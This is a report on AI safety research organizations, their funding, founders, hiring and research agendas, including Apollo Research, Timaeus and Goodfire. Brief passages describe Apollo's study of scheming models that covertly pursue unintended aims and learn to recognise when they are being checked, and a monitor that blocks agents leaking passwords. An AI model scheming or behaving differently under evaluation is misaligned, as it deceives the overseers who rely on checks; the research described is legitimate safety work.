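On January 20, 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The founders had raised this possibility warily in their first announcement, writing that philanthropic or public money would ideally cover everything so that financial incentives did not conflict with safety. Within a couple of months, their Manifund application set out a plan to convert within a year, but the conversion took two and a half years. In the meantime, a separate Apollo foundation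 obtained nonprofit status in the United States.

Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand as the main reason. More companies wanted its research and evaluations than it thought a nonprofit could serve, and it expected safety tools for AI agents to become a large market. The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and others. Apollo did not disclose the amount. It planned to keep funding its governance work and some of its research with philanthropic money.

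Investors can press a company to put revenue first, so Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to take the seat, and Apollo will add a second such director if the board grows to six. The mission director cannot block a decision alone unless the company's rules grant a veto, and Apollo has not described one. The new company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price based on an outside firm's valuation. Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future but intended to spend its remaining funds on related work, such as building the field of evaluations.

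Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes three main lines of work, which are scheming research, monitoring AI agents, and governance, and do not include interpretability. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The researchers are studying whether training on longer tasks makes scheming more likely, and whether attempts to train it away will fail because models learn to recognize when they are being checked.

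The monitoring team sells Watcher, a product for companies that let AI agents write and run code. One part monitors an agent in real time and can block an action, such as leaking a password, or steer the agent back to its task. Another records what agents have done so engineers can study failures afterward. Apollo had also opened a three-person San Francisco office, which it hoped to expand to more than ten people by the end of the year, and was about to open an office in Washington.

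Meanwhile, evaluations had become the scheming team's second priority, a year after Apollo had favored them over interpretability. The team's researchers still run them on frontier models and consider them central to the agenda, but they wrote that they cannot use tests of today's models to predict what the next generation will do.

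## Timaeus and Simplex: research groups built around a theory

Jesse Hoogland attended MATS in the same winter as Hobbhahn, and Hubinger mentored both. Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology startup. His interest in how models develop during training led him to singular learning theory, a mathematical subject founded by Sumio Watanabe. He and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, introduced the theory to AI safety researchers in a series of blog posts.

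Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, came up with the plan for applying it to AI safety. In the summer of 2023 the group ran a conference in Berkeley, with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online. The conference led to a research agenda they called developmental interpretability. They then applied on Manifund, the site through which Hubinger also supported Apollo, for six months of funding to test whether the agenda was viable. By then they had a fourth core member, Stan van Wingerden, a former chief technology officer of a trading firm.

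Hubinger and three other grantmakers gave them $143,000 that August, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). In October the group announced a new organization, Timaeus, with Hubinger as one of its two advisers. Hoogland's MATS mentor had thus become a funder and an adviser, but the central idea came from a mathematician with no recorded link to the program. That fits the Timaeus founder's answer in the 2024 survey that a similar agenda would probably have appeared without MATS.

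### What the shape of the loss reveals

A model's loss is a number that measures how badly it predicts. Every possible setting of the parameters has a loss, so researchers picture a landscape in which training moves the model downhill. Low regions differ in shape. In some, the parameters can move a long way in many directions before the predictions get worse, while in others almost any change makes them worse.

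Singular learning theory measures this difference with the learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the lowest point. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many settings work about equally well and the solution needs little precision. λ therefore measures how complex the learned solution is.

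The theory also describes when an idealized learner, one that weighs all parameter settings by Bayes' rule, should move from one region to another. After n examples, each region has a cost of roughly

nL + λ log n

where L is the region's lowest loss, and the learner favors the region with the lowest cost. While n is small, a simple but less accurate solution can win. As n grows, the first term outweighs the second, and the learner shifts fairly suddenly to a more accurate and more complex solution. Timaeus hoped that structures such as circuits form in shifts of this kind, called phase transitions, so that a change in λ would show when a new structure was forming. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule, so this needed an experiment.

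Hoogland and his collaborators tested it on a language model with 3 million parameters. To estimate λ at one point in training, they made small random changes to the parameters and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means that the loss is flat near those parameter values and λ is low. They repeated this throughout training and found distinct stages, including transitions that did not show in the loss curve (Timaeus, 2024). The stages matched what the model was learning to do, such as predicting common word pairs and, later, repeating what had followed an earlier occurrence of the same word.

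It is less clear whether these stages are phase transitions. A reader commenting on the founding announcement objected that people often use the term for any S-shaped drop in the loss. The person who replied conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions outside toy networks. By February 2024 Timaeus was calling them "developmental stages" instead, because the changes were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. The experiment is good evidence that λ tracks what a small model is learning, even if the analogy with physics turns out to be loose.

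A year later, Timaeus (2025) had estimated λ in models with billions of parameters, and a few hundred random samples were often enough for a consistent result. It acknowledged that its validation of the theory did not show that the methods would work on the largest models or make any model safer. To test the methods' practical value, it began two projects with the UK AI Security Institute. One was meant to test whether λ could distinguish a model that had memorized a test's answers from one that could work them out.

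### From a six-month project to a staff of eight

Timaeus grew from four people at its founding to six in February 2024 and eight in February 2025, and expected to grow to as many as 12 soon after that. Its budget grew much faster, from about $145,000 to around $2.5 million for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 in late 2023, but a few months later Timaeus had only enough money to last until October 2024. It was also paying well below the usual rates in AI safety, and warned that it would eventually lose excellent researchers as a result.

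Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made larger grants. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025, while Manifund lists grants of $2 million and $1.5 million that year. The $1.5 million may be the January money, and the $2 million may have been awarded later.

Timaeus found its first staff among people the founders already knew and through a hiring round in autumn 2023. The Manifund application mentioned a shortlist of researchers to hire. Zach Furman was listed in the announcement as an independent collaborator and was a research assistant at Timaeus four months later. In 2025 Timaeus advertised openly for researchers and engineers. It offered $70,000 to $140,000 a year for remote work starting in April, and the same range for an engineer starting that autumn.

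Of the three core members in the announcement, only Hoogland has a biography that includes a training program. Murfet, who later became head of research, was a tenured mathematician. In early 2024 the organization said its main shortage was senior researchers who could set a direction and lead projects. A program for newcomers is unlikely to produce such researchers quickly.

### How the founders of Simplex met

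Simplex also exists partly because of Gietelink Oldenziel. In AXRP's *36* (2024), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai describe how he brought them together. Riechers was a theoretical physicist with a doctorate in computational mechanics, a theory of prediction developed by Jim Crutchfield and colleagues at the University of California, Davis. Shai was a Stanford neuroscientist who trained rats on simple tasks and had admired the theory for years without finding a use for it.

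Gietelink Oldenziel met Shai at a social event and later wrote to Riechers out of the blue to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought this sounded crazy. The theory describes processes that unfold over time, but a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no loop that carries a state from one step to the next. Further conversations changed his mind, and the three began working with Sarah Marzen, another researcher in the field.

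The training programs became involved only after this. Riechers asked people at Google and elsewhere how he could contribute, and they directed him to MATS, though they wondered whether it was too junior for him. He attended in early 2024 and valued being among people who understood machine learning, which had been a weak area for him. Shai became an affiliate at PIBBSS, which had helped both founders start Simplex, he told AXRP.

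Unlike the three-month PIBBSS fellowship, the affiliate program gives established researchers 6 to 12 months of support tailored to their work and $6,000 to $10,000 a month, according to PIBBSS. This suits a physicist or mathematician who already has a method and needs time to apply it to AI. Shai had begun the work with a separate grant, and the affiliateship supported his move from academia to his own organization. Both Simplex founders came through a program, but they met elsewhere and had chosen their topic before they enrolled.

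### What an optimal predictor has to represent

Computational mechanics starts from a process with hidden states. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin flip, and repeats. An observer who arrives midway and sees a 1 cannot tell whether it was the fixed 1 or a coin flip, but the fixed 1 is twice as likely. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed 1, and the observer knows the machine's state. If a 0 follows, the two explanations become equally likely.

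The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, b, one for each hidden state. After the observer sees a symbol x, Bayes' rule gives a new belief:

b′ = bTₓ / (bTₓ𝟏)

Tₓ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while printing x. Multiplying by 𝟏, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by the total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

An observer who has seen 1 and then 0 gives equal odds to 0 and 1 as the next digit, and so does an observer who knows that a coin flip is coming. But they have different expectations for later digits, so a predictor that kept only its odds for the next digit would lose information it needs to predict the later ones. According to the theory, an optimal predictor has to keep track of the whole belief.

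In a 2024 blog post, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai first described a test of this idea on a transformer. He and his collaborators chose a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Any belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They calculated the fractal, then trained a small four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol.

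The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer after each input, and used linear regression to map them to the three probabilities. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal, though its detail was missing early in training. When the researchers shuffled which input belonged to which belief, the regression put every point at the center of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the regression itself.

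Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) expanded the post into a NeurIPS paper of the same title. They also studied processes in which different beliefs imply the same odds for the next symbol. There the beliefs were spread across several layers instead of being in the last one, apparently because the final step only has to predict the next symbol.

The original experiment showed that the beliefs were present in the activations, but it did not test whether the transformer updated them as the theory describes. The step to real language is also very large. In the podcast, Shai said that the full structure behind internet text would never fit inside even the biggest model, so the model must compress it in some way the theory did not yet explain.

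Simplex (2025) reported progress in explaining how a transformer tracks beliefs that change one symbol at a time, even though its attention mechanism draws information from earlier symbols in parallel. The team rewrote the update equation to allow only what attention can do, and got a distorted pattern. They found approximately that pattern midway through the first layer. This is a stronger test than the first because the researchers predicted an intermediate step of the computation, but they still used toy data.

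### Simplex's funding and staff

In mid-2024, Simplex asked donors on Manifund for enough money to hire two research scientists and two engineers for a year. The founders said that having only two people limited them. They had a first donation of undisclosed size from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Their long-term support came from the Astera Institute, a research organization with an endowment of more than $3 billion. Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025) introduced Simplex as an Astera grantee, while a later Astera job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, describes it as a research team at the institute. This suggests that Simplex has moved closer to its funder, though neither source describes the legal arrangement. An endowment of that size can fund slow theoretical work without requiring a product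 or a new grant application every few months. Apollo never had that kind of funding for its interpretability team.

Simplex said in July 2025 that it was expanding its team but did not give a headcount. Before it could hire, it looked for collaborators by publishing a list of open problems and running a hackathon with PIBBSS and Apart. Eight teams took part, but no public record shows whether any of the participants later got a job at Simplex. Riechers and Shai now run a stream at MATS, and Simplex has mentored PIBBSS fellows.

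### Why they started organizations

Riechers, one of Simplex's two founders, had been about to take a post in Spain that would have led to tenure, but gave it up because he felt the research was too important to do on the side. Once their work was going well, the founders discussed forming an organization, and they did so when, in Riechers's words, "things fell in place". In their funding request, they also gave a practical reason: two people could not build the software, run the experiments and extend the theory at the same time.

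Neither founder explained why he did not take the agenda to a frontier lab. Riechers approached people at Google, but by his account he was asking for advice, and there is no record that he applied for a job or that anyone turned him down.

The founders of Timaeus explained even less in 2023. They had planned a six-month project, and they did not say in their announcement why it became an organization or whether they had considered joining a lab. They did write that AI safety lacked senior researchers and that Timaeus wanted to bring in established scientists, which would have been harder from inside a company. Hoogland later told Manifund that the first grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise could have, which explains the timing but not the decision to form an organization.

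### Timaeus joins Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus merged with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a nonprofit named Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks after the launch, the founders discovered a startup with the same name and renamed the nonprofit Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, leads Resolution, and four of its seven founders, including Hoogland and Murfet, came from Timaeus. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

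Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes its $160 million grant to Resolution as its largest for AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and the need for compute. Manifund credited Timaeus with a fifth of the total and calculated that its own 2023 grants would have returned 53 times their value if they had been shares. The one-fifth share is a guess, and the calculation measures later fundraising, not safety benefits. Manifund was also raising money for its grant program that year.

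This time the founders explained why they had not joined a lab. They expect that some of their research may show that alignment is harder than people hope, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside." They also believe that safety research at the labs has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work there would pull them away from theory. They acknowledge that joining a lab would have made it easier to access models and keep them secure. Resolution still depends on Coefficient Giving, its only funder for now.

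The founders preferred one large organization to several small ones because they want AI systems to do much of the research. This work requires engineers, large amounts of compute and enough security for labs to share unreleased models with them. The founders also want different theories to make up for one another's limits. For example, singular learning theory might show at what point in training to influence a model's behavior, but it cannot determine what that behavior should be. The theory is now one part of a broader program that also includes game theory and methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

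The merger may also have removed a route into the field. Timaeus hired research assistants in its first months, but Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders accept that this could reduce opportunities for such people. One exception so far is in operations, where a Resolution co-founder is offering fellows places on the team that supports its researchers, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*.

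## Leap Laboratories and Decode Research: small organizations that grew from individual projects

Leap Laboratories and Decode Research began as smaller projects than Timaeus and Simplex, which formed around theories that experienced scientists had already developed. Leap grew out of a MATS project by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins. Decode grew out of the work of Joseph Bloom, a researcher living on grants, and Johnny Lin, an engineer who was paying some of his website's bills himself. Rumbelow started a company with a product to sell, while Bloom and Lin maintained free tools for other researchers and kept raising grants.

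The Long-Term Future Fund supported all of them, and had also given MATS $316,000 in June 2022. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), explains why alumni so often came back to the fund. Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, noted that MATS had fewer natural routes into a supervised job than an internship would, and that many fellows went on to grants for independent projects. The fund was short of money. In July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard.

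### Rumbelow's route from MATS to Leap

Rumbelow came to MATS while finishing a PhD at the University of St Andrews, where she also applied AI to digital pathology. Her subject was model-agnostic interpretability, which uses methods that work on many kinds of model because they assume little about how a model is built. MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow* places her in the autumn 2022 cohort. In posts under the name Jessica Mary, she says she did part of the work with Watkins at MATS in January 2023.

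Rumbelow and Watkins were working on prompt generation, in which a researcher chooses an output and searches for the input most likely to produce it. The resulting prompts can expose associations that nobody would think to test. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and represents each token as a series of numbers. When the two researchers grouped GPT-2's tokens by the similarity of those numbers, many groups had an obvious common meaning, but some tokens made no sense. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", an internet username. When asked to repeat one of these tokens, GPT-3 often produced a different word or an evasive answer. The likely cause is that these tokens hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model had not learned how to use them.

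Matthew Gray, who assessed Rumbelow's application to the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $195,000 for Leap's first year, primarily because of this research. Gray also thought the field needed methods that work across different models. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* dates the award to April 14, 2023, about three months after the token work, so Rumbelow spent little or no time as an independent researcher. Gray's reason is stronger evidence of MATS's influence than Hobbhahn's testimonial about Apollo, because it comes from the person who evaluated the grant. But Rumbelow had chosen her field before MATS, and she might have founded a company based on her doctoral research anyway.

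Open Philanthropy made a second grant, of $230,000, mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser, according to its *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*. The two grants totaled $425,000.

### Leap's change of market

Leap Labs' launch post invited investment in Rumbelow's first product idea, a "universal interpretability engine" that would take in a model, ideally with its training data, and return a readable explanation of what the model had learned. The methods had to give consistent results whatever random numbers they started from, and every setting needed a theoretical justification. Rumbelow hoped all the leading AI labs would eventually build such a system into their development process.

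In the comments on the Leap Labs announcement, Rumbelow said the company would probably sell access to the engine over the internet, with free or cheaper access for some researchers. Commenters mostly welcomed the plan, but one questioned its secondary aim of speeding up science with specialized AI models. He thought this might do harm and could amount to "safety washing", and he knew of almost no useful scientific knowledge that had come from interpretability. Rumbelow gave three examples and replied that Leap would use the method only on narrow models, not general ones. The commenter ended by calling the idea quite possibly useful.

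That secondary aim became Leap's business. By December 2024, Speedinvest's *Leap Labs*, a page on the venture investor's job board, listed the company as a provider of automated data exploration tools for scientific research. Leap trains a neural network on a scientific dataset and then extracts the patterns the network has found, hoping that some will be new to the scientists. The AI Conference's *Jugal Patel*, a startup contest entry by Leap's co-founder, gives an example from plant biology, where Leap found a combination of genotype and nutrients that improved root structure. At that point Leap had made two discoveries, had 11 collaborations, and was negotiating its first pilot with an industrial customer. It planned to start with agricultural biology and materials science.

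The new market partly addresses the commenter's worry, since a model of root growth is not a step toward dangerous general AI. But it also makes the work less relevant to AI safety. A tool that extracts patterns from crop data may never need to explain why a language model deceives its users, and agricultural customers have no reason to pay for that capability.

The change also brought in investors. *Leap Laboratories Analysis*, published by the business data company Extruct AI, lists a $3 million round led by Speedinvest, about seven times the two grants combined. MATS also calls Leap venture-funded, which supports the claim that Leap raised investment but doesn't confirm the amount. Extruct AI's date of January 1, 2023 is probably a placeholder, because Rumbelow was still at MATS that month.

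In the launch post, Rumbelow wrote that the field needed more meaningful jobs for alignment researchers nearly as much as it needed the researchers. But no AI safety training program appears in the short biographies of the people she is known to have hired. Patel had a background in finance and operations and had led two startups. Robbie McCorkell, the founding engineer, had led engineering teams for more than ten years. Zohreh Shams, the chief scientist, had a PhD in AI. Andrew Cusick, according to The Org's *Andrew Cusick*, had a PhD in aerospace engineering and had worked on radar at the defense company MBDA. Watkins does not appear among the staff. A company that sells data analysis to scientists needs experienced engineers and people who can sell, and MATS does not train either.

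### How Bloom and Lin joined forces

Joseph Bloom relied on grants for longer. He had studied computational biology and statistics in Melbourne and worked as a data scientist at a software startup before attending the first edition of ARENA. A reference told the Long-Term Future Fund that he was among the top three participants. The fund gave him $50,000 to study decision transformers, which choose actions in an environment such as a simple game. He had already found circuits in one of these models.

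Thomas Larsen, who assessed that application, encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs as well, because he thought people were generally more productive at an organization than alone. He named Redwood, Conjecture and Ought as possible employers, but expected that none would hire Bloom because so many people wanted those jobs. He thought the grant made sense if none did.

While independent, Bloom led ARENA's career development program and became one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular free software package for examining transformers. He then joined MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort with Nanda as his mentor, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. He already had a funded research record by then, as well as his work on TransformerLens, so MATS was not his way into interpretability.

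Lin has no recorded link to a training program. A former Apple engineer who had built privacy apps, he created Neuronpedia in summer 2023 as a reference work on the individual neurons of the smallest version of GPT-2. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he turned explaining neurons into an online role-playing game with pixel art and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, but the game served only one narrow research question. His first grant lasted three months, and as it was about to run out, he wrote in an early post on Neuronpedia that he had been paying for servers himself. He was also open to selling a stake to an investor, so Neuronpedia might have become a company like Leap.

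Grants let him avoid that. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that Bloom and Lin received separate grants through the site before they began collaborating. In early 2024, while Bloom was at MATS, they closed the game and rebuilt Neuronpedia for researchers using sparse autoencoders. According to the announcement, Neuronpedia had one year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Lin worked on it full-time, and Bloom helped set its direction.

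The two co-founded Decode Research to support Neuronpedia and SAELens, Bloom's software library for training sparse autoencoders. Decode has little formal structure of its own. According to the donation page *Decode*, the organization is hosted by Ashgro, which provides a legal home for other groups' projects.

### What the tools let researchers do

A sparse autoencoder trained with SAELens has thousands of unlabeled entries. Once a researcher uploads it to Neuronpedia, the website gives each entry its own page, which shows the passages of text that activate the entry most strongly and a language model's guess at what those passages have in common.

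Those passages can be misleading, because an entry whose strongest examples are all about Mondays might also respond to other days, or to schedules in general. So the site lets users test whether an entry responds as expected to new text. They can also enter a prompt to see which entries it activates, or strengthen an entry to see how the model's output changes.

Without a shared site, each team would have to build and pay for its own database and servers. Neuronpedia hosts the transcoders that Dunefsky and Chlenski trained during their MATS project, as well as dictionaries from Apollo and Goodfire. In March 2025, when Lin released the site's code for anyone to copy, the site covered 11 models and held more than 50 million explanations. By autumn 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) listed almost 40 models.

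In 2024, Bloom and Lin called themselves cautiously optimistic about sparse autoencoders, and hoped that if the technique failed, their tools would help the field discover this quickly. Lin has since added other methods, including one from Anthropic that translates a model's activations into ordinary text. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models, returning to the site's original subject on a much larger scale.

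Much of this newer material comes from frontier labs. Of the nine releases that Neuronpedia featured in autumn 2026, seven came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or researchers in Anthropic's fellowship. The site makes the labs' methods available to outsiders, but it depends on the labs to publish them, and Anthropic now helps fund it.

The other supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and an OpenAI grant program. Some of the money came through people who already knew the founders. In a comment on Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Nanda wrote that he had suggested Decode apply there for computing power to generate more pages, and that he expected to pay for at least part of the work himself. He had mentored Bloom at MATS, so the program trained one of Decode's founders and also connected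 Decode with a donor.

### How long the jobs lasted

The table lists everyone whom public sources name as a founder or employee of either organization. The profiles of Leap's staff other than Rumbelow are undated, so some of these employees may have left.

| Person | Before | Training program | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Rumbelow | University of St Andrews | MATS | Chief executive, Leap |
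| Jugal Patel | Startups and finance | None listed | Chief operating officer, Leap |
| Robbie McCorkell | Engineering management | None listed | Chief technology officer, Leap |
| Zohreh Shams | AI research | None listed | Chief scientist, Leap |
| Andrew Cusick | MBDA | None listed | Lead machine learning engineer, Leap |
| Joseph Bloom | Data science, then grants | ARENA and MATS | UK AI Security Institute |
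| Johnny Lin | Apple and a privacy startup | None listed | Neuronpedia |

Only two of the seven came through a training program, and both were founders. Other alumni have used Decode's tools, but none is on record as an employee. Neuronpedia announced a fellowship in August 2025, so a few newcomers may have worked with it since.

Rumbelow's job at Leap is the longest continuous one held by any program alumnus at the two organizations. MATS still listed her as Leap's chief executive in March 2026, almost three years after the first grant. McCorkell rose from founding engineer to chief technology officer, which suggests that the company could offer a career as well as a job. However, Leap's purpose changed because it found its market in scientific data rather than AI safety.

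Lin has worked on Neuronpedia for more than three years. He could change direction as the research did, since his users paid nothing and he had no product to protect. He has relied on a series of grants, the first for three months and a later one for a year. Because the code is public, others could run the site if he had to stop.

Bloom left much sooner. He still gave Decode as his affiliation in the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, but by that April he was running an interpretability team at the UK AI Security Institute that worked on the risks of deceptive models. He now leads the institute's work on model transparency. He has not said publicly whether money influenced the move. In a 2026 post in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, he praised the institute's incentives, writing that its staff work in the public interest and cannot have significant conflicts of interest. SAELens stayed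 with Decode after he left, and by November 2025 about 1,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

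## Goodfire: a venture-funded company that hired program alumni

Goodfire, which started in San Francisco in 2024, is the only one of the six organizations with no founder on record as having been through a training program. Eric Ho had founded RippleMatch, an AI recruiting startup, and Dan Balsam had been its founding engineer and head of AI, according to South Park Commons' *Goodfire*. Tom McGrath had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Contrary Research, which profiles startups, reports that he left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community of technologists deciding what to work on next, and set out to start a company that would make interpretability useful. He connected with Ho and Balsam after writing a document that matched many of their beliefs.

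Program alumni therefore joined Goodfire mainly as employees, and the company had far more money than a young nonprofit could expect. In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). A later Goodfire job posting put the total raised at $57 million, so about $7 million must have come earlier. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital led that round, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) lists Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the other investors. Juniper Ventures, which had just invested in Apollo, also took part.

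Goodfire's funding of about $207 million is more than Coefficient Giving later granted to Resolution, and far more than the $143,000 Timaeus started with. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, as Apollo now is, but its investors still expect a return, so it needs paying customers in a way that Timaeus and Simplex never have.

Mark Bissell, an engineer, was one of the first ten or so employees. By February 2026, Goodfire had more than 40. That is the latest available figure and may be well out of date, since the company has had ten months and a new $150 million to hire with.

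### How many of the staff came through MATS?

Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, recommended MATS to people moving into interpretability and said that "a lot of our full-time staff" had come through it. She was speaking in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview released with the February 2026 funding news. Deng had been at the company since its early days, so she probably knew most of her colleagues' backgrounds. But she gave no number, and "a lot" could mean six or 25 in a company of just over 40 people.

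Biographies and bylines allow a partial check. The roster below includes the founders, anyone whom Goodfire, MATS or a colleague identifies as staff, and anyone who signed a post on Goodfire's blog up to February 2026. It excludes known fellows. Each date is the earliest public record of the person at Goodfire, so some people started months earlier. The roster lists a training program only if a biography or the person's own account mentions it. "None listed" means an earlier employer is known but no program is, and "Not established" means neither is known.

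| Person | Earliest record at Goodfire | Before Goodfire | Training program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Ho | 2024 (founder) | RippleMatch | None listed |
| Dan Balsam | 2024 (founder) | RippleMatch | None listed |
| Tom McGrath | 2024 (founder) | Google DeepMind | None listed |
| Myra Deng | December 2024 | Two Sigma | None listed |
| Liv Gorton | January 2025 | Not established | Not established |
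| Nam Nguyen | January 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Nicholas Wang | February 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Dron Hazra | April 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Max Loeffler | April 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Murat Cubuktepe | April 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Levon Avagyan | April 2025 | Not established | Not established |
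| Nick Cammarata | May 2025 | OpenAI | None listed |
| Mark Bissell | May 2025 | Palantir | None listed |
| Lee Sharkey | June 2025 | Apollo | None listed |
| Dan Braun | August 2025 | Apollo | None listed |
| Lucius Bushnaq | August 2025 | Apollo | AI Safety Camp |
| Michael Byun | October 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Michael Pearce | October 2025 | Physics PhD, Stanford | MATS |
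| Jack Merullo | October 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Atticus Geiger | October 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Ekdeep Singh Lubana | October 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Owen Lewis | October 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Michael Anderson | February 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Tucker Fross | February 2026 | Not established | Not established |

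Michael Pearce is the only confirmed MATS alumnus among these 24 people. Bushnaq came through AI Safety Camp. Eight others have a known earlier employer and no listed program, and there is too little information to classify the remaining 14. A few of those 14 may never have been employees, because Goodfire's early fellowship ended with a co-authored blog post, and bylines don't show who was a fellow and who was on staff.

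The roster is also incomplete. If everyone on it was working at Goodfire in February 2026, it omits at least 17 employees. Out of a staff of 41, anywhere from 1 to 32 could have attended MATS.

The true number is unlikely to be close to one. Founders, team leaders and podcast guests have the most visible careers, and they are also the most likely to have come from a frontier lab or an earlier company. A researcher who finished MATS a year or two ago is more likely to be among the 14 unclassified people or the missing 17.

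Goodfire's description of its team doesn't mention MATS. It lists founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from companies such as Palantir. The omission is weak evidence against Deng, since customers and investors are more likely to recognize those names than that of a 12-week fellowship. Pearce, who came from Stanford, would also count toward both Deng's remark about MATS and the company's claim to have recruited from top research universities. Deng is probably right that the program supplied several of the researchers, but nothing so far shows that it supplied most of the company.

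### Getting a job at Goodfire

Goodfire ran a small fellowship to try out newcomers. The listing *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability* offered early-career researchers and engineers a paid, mentored project lasting one to two months, with all compute costs covered. Another version of the listing asked for about 20 hours a week. Fellows worked on an assigned project, followed an established method and finished with a co-authored blog post. Goodfire was still offering the fellowship after its April 2025 funding round, and described it as a pathway to a full-time job.

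At 20 hours a week, a fellow would have worked roughly 90 to 170 hours, compared with 480 in the MATS research phase. The fellowship was long enough for an employer to judge someone's work, but too short to turn a beginner into a researcher. The part-time schedule also suited people who could not leave a degree or a job for three months.

In October 2025 Goodfire (2025) announced a more demanding version, a three-month, full-time program held in person in San Francisco. The company planned to take "several" research fellows and research engineering fellows, match each with a senior researcher before the start, and require each to produce a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure by the end. Applicants needed deep experience in a neighboring field, such as large-scale reinforcement learning or distributed systems, and the ability to carry out a project independently, but no background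 in interpretability. Goodfire was especially keen on strong engineers who wanted to switch fields.

Goodfire's fellowship is almost as long as the main MATS program but suits people later in their careers. MATS expects fellows to learn research skills during the program, while Goodfire wanted people who could contribute to its core projects almost immediately, so it could make sense to do MATS first and then apply. Fellows also needed permission to work in the United States, which ruled out many people who could have joined a program in London. Goodfire warned in its job posting that a permanent position was not guaranteed, although exceptional performance might lead to one.

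Goodfire has not published how many fellows it took or later hired. In the podcast, Bissell named two, Eric Bigelow and Daniel Wurgaft, who had compared prompting and steering with Lubana. Steering means changing a model's activations directly while it runs. The researchers found that the two methods have closely related effects, so they could use steering experiments to predict how many examples of bad behavior a prompt must contain before the model starts to copy them. It is unclear whether either fellow later joined the staff.

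Goodfire's researchers also meet newcomers as MATS mentors. The MATS page *Lee Sharkey* lists what Sharkey looks for in applicants to his London stream: their scientific record, mathematics and engineering skills, knowledge of the safety literature, and whether they are conscientious enough to finish a project. In an earlier cohort he deliberately chose people with different strengths and thought it worked well. He and each fellow choose a project together, because in his experience people do better research on a question they want to answer.

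Pearce was Sharkey's fellow in 2024, when Sharkey was at Apollo, and both now work at Goodfire. A mentor who has watched someone work for 12 weeks knows far more about them than an interviewer would, but there is no evidence that Sharkey recommended Pearce, so the connection may be a coincidence. Neither Sharkey nor MATS promises fellows a job at Goodfire.

A London fellow who wants to follow Pearce to Goodfire may also have to move. According to Goodfire's careers page, *Join us in shaping the future of AI*, all its jobs are in person, five days a week, in San Francisco. But one of the Latent Space hosts said Sharkey works in a London office, so either Goodfire makes exceptions or the page is out of date.

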